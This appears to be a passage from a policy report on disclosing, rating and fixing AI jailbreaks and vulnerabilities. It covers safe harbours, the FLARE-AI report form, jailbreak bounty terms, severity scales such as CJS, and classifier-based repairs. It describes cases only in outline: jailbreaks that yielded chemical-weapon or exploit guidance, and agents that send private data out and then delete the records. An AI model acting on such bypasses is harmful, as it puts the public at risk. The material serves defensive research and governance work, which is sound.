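Organisers tried the approach at DEF CON in 2024, where hundreds of participants worked from detailed model cards and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial shows that the process can work among people who have agreed to it. In ordinary use, developers would have to accept rulings that cost them money, and they have little reason to do so unless customers or governments demand it.

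An appeal also does not protect someone who fears being sued for looking for flaws. Testing whether a model gives out dangerous information usually breaks its developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. In Piao's sample, 67% of the policies that mention AI contain some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. That comes to about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five.

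Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a written safe harbour may not protect people who report them. A developer could fix this by promising to protect anyone who looks for jailbreaks in good faith and reports them privately, whether or not it pays for the reports. But its promise would not bind other companies or prosecutors.

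The movement for safe harbours overlaps with the one for standard reports. Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Some of the people involved then built a reporting form that anyone can use.

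### One report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that the pharmacy assistant from the earlier example accepts forged prescriptions. The same approach works on a second chain's assistant, which runs on another developer's model.

The form has eight steps. The pharmacist's answers to the opening questions about harm and intent classify the case as a vulnerability. Another opening question is whether the flaw involves sexual material about children. If the pharmacist had answered yes, the form would have stopped the submission and directed the pharmacist to the proper authorities.

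The pharmacist then enters optional contact details and names the affected systems, choosing "unknown" for the model versions. Next, the pharmacist selects the kind of harm the flaw could do, before writing a description. Choosing physical harm opens a list of more specific harms. The pharmacist also indicates separately how serious the flaw is for one person and for society. Some of the experts had requested this distinction because flattery or subtle misinformation may look minor in one conversation but do great damage across millions.

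Because someone could use this flaw deliberately, the form adds questions about what an attacker would want and what access they would need. The pharmacist explains how to reproduce the problem, attaches screenshots and states a plan to publish within 30 days. The longest version of the form has 30 fields, but only six answers are required.

In the last step, the pharmacist downloads the report as a file that other organisations' software can read, and chooses who should get it. Based on the answers, the form suggests recipients such as the two model developers and CERT/CC. The list of recipients consists of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, so the pharmacist may have to contact the two chains separately. By default the website keeps no copy of the report, so attackers cannot break into it and steal a collection of unfixed flaws.

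A report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, its system for managing vulnerability cases. Staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. Carnegie Mellon University says they can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. If CERT/CC takes the case, this could spare the pharmacist most of the remaining work.

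Much of the delivery system was unfinished when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. To report a flaw to any other organisation, the finder had to download the report and send it. The developers do not appear to have published any figures on its use since then. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues leave the more important test, whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling, to future work.

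One of the connections has already become less useful. CERT/CC announced that CISA would launch its own system, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and accept vulnerability reports only through that system after 17 November. CERT/CC can still help with reports sent to the older VINCE, but a finder who wants CISA to act needs to use VINCE-NT.

### The dispute over jailbreak reports

A better reporting form helps little if the developer does not want jailbreak reports or accepts them only if the researcher keeps them secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain of both problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's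 agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

These terms do not clearly allow a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that finders cannot see.

Other companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. The report included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account of one report, and someone at xAI may have read and acted on it. But a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether to wait, try someone else or warn the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains some of the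 silence.

Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and could flag a bad answer but not explain the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

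The argument about sessions does not work for weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session. It suits ordinary security, where the main worry is that one customer will get at another's data. Google's argument that jailbreaks are hard to fix is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had blocked, so a bounty might pay for an endless series of variations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about the difficulty, that is a reason not to pay for every report. Google could still give specialists an address for detailed reports and have someone answer them.

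Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, and they may need to keep some details secret afterward. A small variation on a blocked jailbreak may still work, and instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model that produced them. The usual software practice of publishing full technical details after a patch is therefore too permissive for the worst jailbreaks.

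The public can learn that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took without learning how to carry it out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allow finders to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also make exceptions to confidentiality for telling governments and other affected developers. Eventually, they want a neutral coordinator to manage these reports.

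Their terms would also be better for developers, because the current terms put off people whose help developers need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Someone who refuses to sign may publish a jailbreak on social media without warning the developer. Transluce's disclosure policy avoids this problem by combining advance notice with the freedom to publish.

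Anthropic already offers more open terms for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, because concern about the model's hacking abilities had reportedly led the US government to suspend access to it within days of its launch. They may be right, but cyberattack jailbreaks also differ in practice from those that help with biological weapons. People can patch a program, which makes help with attacking it much less useful, but they can't patch the human body against a biological weapon.

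### More reports than anyone can read

An open channel also needs people to read what arrives. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. The company blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already warned in March about a surge of AI-written reports, some about bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

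Google's open-source bug bounty started in August 2022 and paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Google still accepts reports of supply-chain weaknesses, which could let someone tamper with the code before it reaches users. Google plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. The suspension does not cover Google's separate bounty for AI products, but AI tools can produce reports about AI models just as quickly.

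Too many invalid reports can reduce the number of flaws a company fixes, even when people are finding more real ones. In an example with invented numbers, a team can check 20 reports a day. It used to receive ten, half of them valid, but now receives 100, ten of them valid. If it picks reports at random, it confirms two real flaws a day instead of five, and the backlog grows by 80 reports a day. A filter that removed 90% of the invalid reports and 10% of the valid ones would leave 18 a day, nine of them valid, and the team could check them all.

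One way to filter reports is to limit who may submit them, as GitHub did with its private scheme in July. But the finder's experience is becoming a poor guide to the quality of a report. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. A scheme open only to established researchers would have excluded this report.

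Asking finders whether they used AI does not solve the problem either, because Otto's report would have carried the same label as a report of an invented bug. Two of the companies in Piao's sample have policies on AI-assisted reports, and at least one requires finders to disclose AI use.

Companies can also ask finders to do more of the work. Google is steering people towards its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source code. A working patch is usually easier to judge than a claim that something is wrong. Asking for patches makes sense for open-source software, but an outsider cannot retrain a company's AI model and submit the result, so companies have to ask for better evidence of AI flaws instead. OpenAI, for example, offers a bonus for reliable demonstrations and requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time.

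Software could do some of the checking before a person reads the report. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls for machine-readable evidence and better grouping of duplicates, after one team produced more than 100 critical findings in 48 hours. Grouping is especially useful for jailbreaks, because many reports may describe small variations on one method. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a system should compare reports by meaning, since a search for identical wording would miss these variations.

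Cattell and colleagues would go further and have software rerun the finder's examples. A developer that hosts its own model could run a reported jailbreak a hundred times overnight and measure how often it works. Deciding whether the answers are harmful is harder to automate. If a developer used software like FAR.AI's to reject reports, it could discard nearly a quarter of the valid ones. It would be safer to use the software's score to decide which reports people read first.

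## Rating how serious an AI vulnerability is

Even after filtering out invalid reports, a company may have more real flaws than it can fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws it has found in other people's software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about one in eight of those reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, though some of the reports may still be false alarms. According to CyberScoop, three security groups, including OWASP, warned in a joint report that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

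A severity rating is meant to help a team decide which flaws to repair first. With AI, a rating can also affect whether a government intervenes. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak that the company considered minor. There was no agreed scale for settling the disagreement.

### Three ways to rate a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The rater records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, and whether it requires an account or a user's help. The rater also records how much the attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program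 typically scores 9.8. If the attack works only when a user visits a malicious web page, the score drops to 8.8. This base score does not measure how likely an attack is.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses more than 1,400 features of a flaw and its surroundings, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* EPSS does not account for how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation.

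Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed, is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. In CISA's version, the user answers whether attacks have begun, whether attackers could automate them, how much control they would gain, and how an attack would affect the organisation's work and the public. The possible results are "track", "track*" (watch more closely), "attend" and "act". If attackers are taking over a hospital's patient-records server through a flaw that is easy to exploit automatically, the hospital should act, which means repairing the flaw as soon as possible. If the same flaw is in a computer that runs a lobby screen, and nobody has attacked it yet, the hospital can track it and patch it in the next routine update.

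### How well the scores pick out exploited flaws

FIRST tested CVSS and EPSS on about 139,000 published vulnerabilities in October 2023. It compared the flaws an organisation would have repaired under each scoring system with the ones attackers exploited over the following 30 days.

| Repair rule | Share of all flaws repaired | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of repairs that dealt with an exploited flaw |
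|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of at least 7 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS estimate of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Attackers used about 2.8% of the flaws that month, so a team choosing at random would have been right that often. A team using CVSS would have been right only 4% of the time. Resilient Cyber cites research from the Association for Computing Machinery that found CVSS alone no better than random choice. It also reports that EPSS can catch as many exploited flaws as CVSS with an eighth of the repair work.

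The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which was never designed to predict attacks. EPSS also missed more than a third of the exploited flaws at this threshold. FIRST's exploitation data come largely from sensors that detect known attacks, so the data probably miss quiet attacks on a few valuable targets. Still, a rule that marks more than half of all flaws as urgent doesn't much help a team that can repair only a few. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

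None of these methods transfers easily to jailbreaks. If a jailbroken chatbot helps a stranger plan an attack, the chatbot's data and service may be unharmed, so the jailbreak would score zero on a strict reading of CVSS. EPSS depends on years of records showing which numbered flaws attackers used. To build an equivalent for jailbreaks, developers would have to pool records of the jailbreaks they see in their traffic. SSVC is easier to adapt because it needs no such history, but its questions would have to change.

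### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks. In early July the company published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access to powerful models for defensive use. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

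| Axis | What it rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Public tools or weaker AI models can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
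| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal even if only an expert in prompting could reproduce it.

The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which can later be raised but not lowered. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single answer from the model may be dangerous enough to need a response, there may be no way to block the jailbreak soon, or an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses. *Anthropic widens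 Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale, with CJS-4 for a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack and CJS-0 for a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials.

Stopping at zero capability gain makes sense because developers deliberately block some harmless requests. Fable 5's safety classifiers block any cybersecurity request that doesn't look very clearly safe, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore gain only behaviour that other models provide without a bypass. In the case behind the suspension, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities,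 and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If those tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing new.

Severity also depends on the quality of the answers. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if a jailbreak produces many false leads that only an expert could sort out. Earlier research found that a jailbreak can make a model less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". But Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the effect disappears as models improve, so raters should check the quality of a jailbroken model's answers rather than assume they are poor.

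### How Log4Shell goes from severe to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used free logging library Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model and uses it to find this flaw at different times.

In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives an attacker something valuable they couldn't get elsewhere, so its capability gain is high. The rater then rates the other three axes. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, its breadth would be zero and the total might be too low. The rater could then raise the level, because Anthropic's first reason for an increase covers a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

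In the present-day version, the jailbroken model finds the same flaw in the same way, but any vulnerability scanner can now detect Log4Shell. The jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, so its capability gain is zero and the rater assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j rather than the jailbreak, and an unpatched server is as exposed as ever.

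A rater must therefore know what attackers can already do, which is harder than the example suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates finding vulnerabilities from developing working exploits. It found that Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. A jailbreak of such a model could have a high capability gain for one task and a low one for the other. The rater should at least record which task the score refers to.

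The other difficulty is deciding which tools to count. Anthropic includes other widely available AI models, some of which have weak safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a harmful response to 44% of 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Every closed model from a leading developer was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in Grok 4.5 for $24. If raters count everything an attacker can get from Grok 4.5 this way, a similar jailbreak in a competitor's model may appear to add nothing, and each company could excuse its own weakness by pointing to the others.

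Raters could avoid this by leaving out anything that attackers can get only through another jailbreak that a developer could block. They would still count tools that companies offer openly and open-weight models, which nobody can take back. A low score would then mean that blocking the jailbreak would make little difference.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Companies disagreed about the right baseline for comparison before the CJS scale existed. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and later joined by Amazon and Meta. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies may benefit from common practices.

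In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system. It resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the more important change is that the proposal comes from the Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had not named either company among its partners. If the Forum's members adopt the system, a government could compare reports from several companies without converting between their private scales. But the members would still be writing the rules for rating their own products.

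### Adding up ranks

A score of 4 for capability gain does not mean twice the gain of a score of 2. The numbers are ranks, so their sum does not measure danger. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 on the other axes. Another scores 2 for ease of weaponization and 1 on each of the others. Both add up to 5, although the first gives expert help with a single target and the second gives slight help with several. A company might reasonably treat them very differently.

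Adding the points would be the right calculation if each extra point on any axis multiplied the expected harm by the same factor, such as three. Anthropic could defend the sum on this basis because the scale is meant to be roughly logarithmic, but nobody has shown that the steps are equal. In the 2012 study of software vulnerabilities by Bilge and Dumitraş, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after a vulnerability was made public. If jailbreaks behave at all similarly, the step from secret to public could outweigh every other step on the scale.

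FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the attacker's cost in dollars, so it makes sense to say that one jailbreak costs five times as much as another. However, the cost of finding a jailbreak does not show how much harm it can do.

The CJS scale mainly has to rank the worst jailbreaks first, so it can be useful without perfect arithmetic. Anthropic admits that any scoring method will be imperfect. Developers could test the scale by asking security experts to compare pairs of jailbreaks without seeing their scores. If the experts often judged the jailbreak with the lower total to be more dangerous, the weights would need to change. Until someone runs such a test, companies should publish all four scores, not just the level, so that others can see how a jailbreak got its rating.

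### When a rating goes out of date

In the Log4Shell example, the rating falls as public tools improve, but ratings can also rise. If someone posts a secret jailbreak online, its discoverability goes from the lowest score to the highest within hours. Someone else may write a program that applies it automatically. The jailbreak may also work on the developer's next model, which could be far more capable.

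Anthropic gives a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score if a trusted finder is keeping it confidential, so a finder who cooperates makes the report look less urgent. A finder who wants a quick response could raise the score by publishing. The jailbreak may also stay secret for less time than the score implies, because others can find it independently. The developer would do better to score how hard the jailbreak is to find and record separately whether it is public.

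FIRST updates EPSS estimates daily, which is practical only because the process is automated. Developers could date each jailbreak rating and reassess it after events such as a leak, a new model release or a second report of the same technique. They could also keep each jailbreak as a test and run it on every new model. A low rating would then postpone a decision without developers losing track of the jailbreak.

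### Biology, behavioural flaws and agents

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and parts of it would be wrong for biological weapons. It gives the highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that AI could lower the barriers to creating biological threats. A jailbreak that made a dangerous pathogen available to thousands of novices might be worse than one that saved a few specialists some time. Breadth would also be misleading, because a single pathogen could cause a pandemic, while a hacking technique that works on only one vulnerability has limited uses.

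The four axes could still be a starting point if biologists rewrote the scoring rules. Another approach is to test jailbreaks on standard tasks from several fields. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses five such tasks, each from a different category of risk, and gives more credit for accurate, specific answers than for vague ones. Even then, a score of 3 in biology may not be as serious as a score of 3 in hacking, so governments should not set one threshold for both.

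Behavioural flaws fit even less well. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions could hurt many people, but the flaw would score zero on the CJS scale because it gives no attacker a new capability. A scale for such flaws would need to cover how often the behaviour occurs, how many people encounter it and how badly it affects them. FLARE-AI partly does this by having finders rate the harm to one person and the harm to society separately.

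The CJS scale also leaves out what an AI agent can do where a company uses it. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes rating attacks on agents from 0 to 6 by the worst action the agent took. An agent that ignores hidden instructions and completes only the user's task gets 0. An agent that sends private material to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it gets 6, because the second action makes the first one worse. The rater does not add up the actions, so a dozen harmless steps cannot outweigh one disastrous one.

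The method revealed problems that a count of successful attacks had missed. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, one defence appeared to stop every attack, but the agent had still acted outside the scope of its task. A panel of AI models mostly agreed with the ratings that a program computed from the agents' logs. However, the models were all weak at recognising chains of actions that got steadily worse, so a company should not rely on them alone for the most serious cases. A company could use the CJS scale to rate the jailbreak and a scale like this one to decide which of its agents to restrict first.

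### Developers grading their own products

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has reasons to rate them low, because a severe rating could hurt sales, attract regulators or help someone who later sues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks of its safety classifiers through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and judges the reports by its "sole criteria and discretion" and an internal rubric.

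Finders have the opposite incentive, because they usually earn more money and attention for a severe flaw. But the developer makes the decision, so its bias matters more. The rule that a CJS level can only go up gives limited protection, since a developer could still choose low scores on the four axes, most easily on capability gain, where a zero ends the process.

Publishing the scoring rules lets outsiders check a rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rules detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. They support the CJS scale and want other developers to work on it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with named competitors also sets a good precedent, because someone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

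But public rules do not guarantee consistent ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 59 CVSS users rate vulnerabilities they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. CVSS had been in use for well over a decade by then. People who rate jailbreaks will probably be at least as inconsistent at first, even when they have no financial interest in the rating.

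Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include the decision in published statistics. Appeals would take less work than having outsiders rate every report, and the statistics would show whether a company regularly rated jailbreaks too low. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an outside organisation rate vulnerabilities, using the same rules for every developer.

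Someone also has to be responsible for the rules. Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The system covers jailbreaks and other problems, such as data poisoning and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the project and so has an interest in the choice. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OWASP would be more independent than a single developer or the Frontier Model Forum, but it would still need to keep companies from voting on disputes about their own models.

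A jailbreak remains usable during an appeal over its rating, so the developer should respond according to the higher of the two proposed ratings until the expert decides. If the lower rating turns out to be right, the developer will have fixed a minor flaw sooner than necessary.

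## Fixing a model after a weakness is found

Developers fix a weakness in a language model either by changing the system around it or by training the whole model further and testing whether it behaves better. Engineers can usually fix ordinary software by rewriting the lines of code that cause the problem, and can then show exactly what changed. Developers can't do this with a language model because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that were set together during training, and nobody can identify the few that make it vulnerable to a particular jailbreak.

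### The repairs open to a developer

| Repair | Speed | Cost | Completeness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a safety classifier | Hours to weeks | Training a small model, then running it on every request | Can block a method and many of its variants, but the model keeps the dangerous ability | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Train the model further | Slower, because the new version needs thorough testing | High | Makes attacks work less often, rarely never | Overcautious answers and other changes in behaviour |
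| Change the model's instructions | Almost immediate | Very low | Weak, because an attacker may get the model to ignore them | Changes to ordinary answers |
| Limit an agent's tools | Fast if the controls exist | Low | Reliably prevents certain actions, though an attacker can still fool the model | Lost features |
| Restrict who has access | Fast, unless users need identity checks | Staff time for checking users | Keeps out most attackers, but an approved user may be malicious or get hacked | Legitimate users shut out |
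| Withdraw the model | Same day | Lost revenue | Complete for a hosted model, impossible for published weights | Everyone loses the model |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the simplest classifier is a general language model asked whether each exchange is harmful. This is quick to set up but expensive to run on heavy traffic. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal calculations, costs very little, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

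Further training can teach a model to refuse a kind of request, but it leaves the underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that someone who can retrain a model may undo its safety training with a few dozen harmful examples. Repeated fixes can also make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, but a little retraining can often restore it. The same knowledge may also be useful to doctors or security staff.

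Full retraining also costs too much for frequent small fixes, according to *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025). The paper proposes a small add-on that developers could send out between versions, as software companies do with patches. It increases Llama 2 7B's parameter count by only 0.003%. The developer trains the add-on to make a flawed model answer more like a safer one, so the method is useful only if a safer model already exists.

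Withdrawing a hosted model is the quickest way to fix a weakness completely. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, the day the US government's order took effect, and restored it on 1 July. The 19-day suspension stopped attackers from misusing the model but also prevented anyone from using it to fix software.

### Anthropic's classifier update

Anthropic used those weeks to repair the weakness that Amazon's researchers had reported. It trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in their report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

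The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, so it does not show how well the classifier handles variants. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and if that is right, it matters more than the percentage.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expected some of this because it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, since no classifier is perfect. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may then unlock only requests within that margin.

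For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. They should allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, falls in between. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work but blocks a large share of it as a safety margin. It can adjust this margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

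A larger margin can make a classifier refuse many more harmless requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier stops 95 of them and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless requests. With a larger margin, it stops 99 and wrongly refuses 1%. The change stops four more harmful requests and refuses about 5,000 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the four requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is a bad one if they would only have helped someone find bugs that any scanner can find.

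According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique reached only into the margin, so the update probably added little security, and it had some drawbacks for programmers. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the government order.

Anthropic had been even more restrictive in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the launch, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain lab results, for example, but requests about virology and drug design still go to the weaker model.

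When mistakes could be catastrophic, it is sensible to block broadly first and narrow the block later. This works only if the developer does narrow it. Until then, users who get worse answers may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

A better design can reduce both missed attacks and needless refusals. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and testers found two classes of attack that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

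To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues then had a lightweight detector screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in early 2025. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Redesigning a system takes longer than training a classifier on the latest attack, but it can close a gap that would otherwise keep producing new jailbreaks.

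### Learning to block a jailbreak from a few examples

Much of the research on faster repair builds on an idea from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to. The paper tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak and three language models.

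For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers gave the defence as few as one successful example. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals, a step they call proliferation. The researchers trained a classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests. With one example of each kind, the best method cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. It refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before.

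Without the generated attacks, the best method left an average success rate of about 12% across the original and altered attacks. With them, the rate was about 1.3%. This is good evidence that a developer can use a report to block more than a single prompt. But the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it gets past the new classifier.

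Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can detect a jailbreak after it succeeds, and they warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause great harm. The method suits misuse that takes many conversations, because the developer can step in before the attacker finishes.

Later systems try to detect new attacks themselves. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for requests unlike those in its training data and learns from them. It reached its best defence against a new wave of attacks after a median of two training updates, compared with four for a standard classifier. However, it can miss harmful requests that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six new threats that had got past a commercial classifier. On two of them, it detected nothing unusual and so never adapted.

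Ming and colleagues built their own system for Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells the classifier. It has run on customers' traffic since April 2026. A repair goes through these steps:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. AI models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
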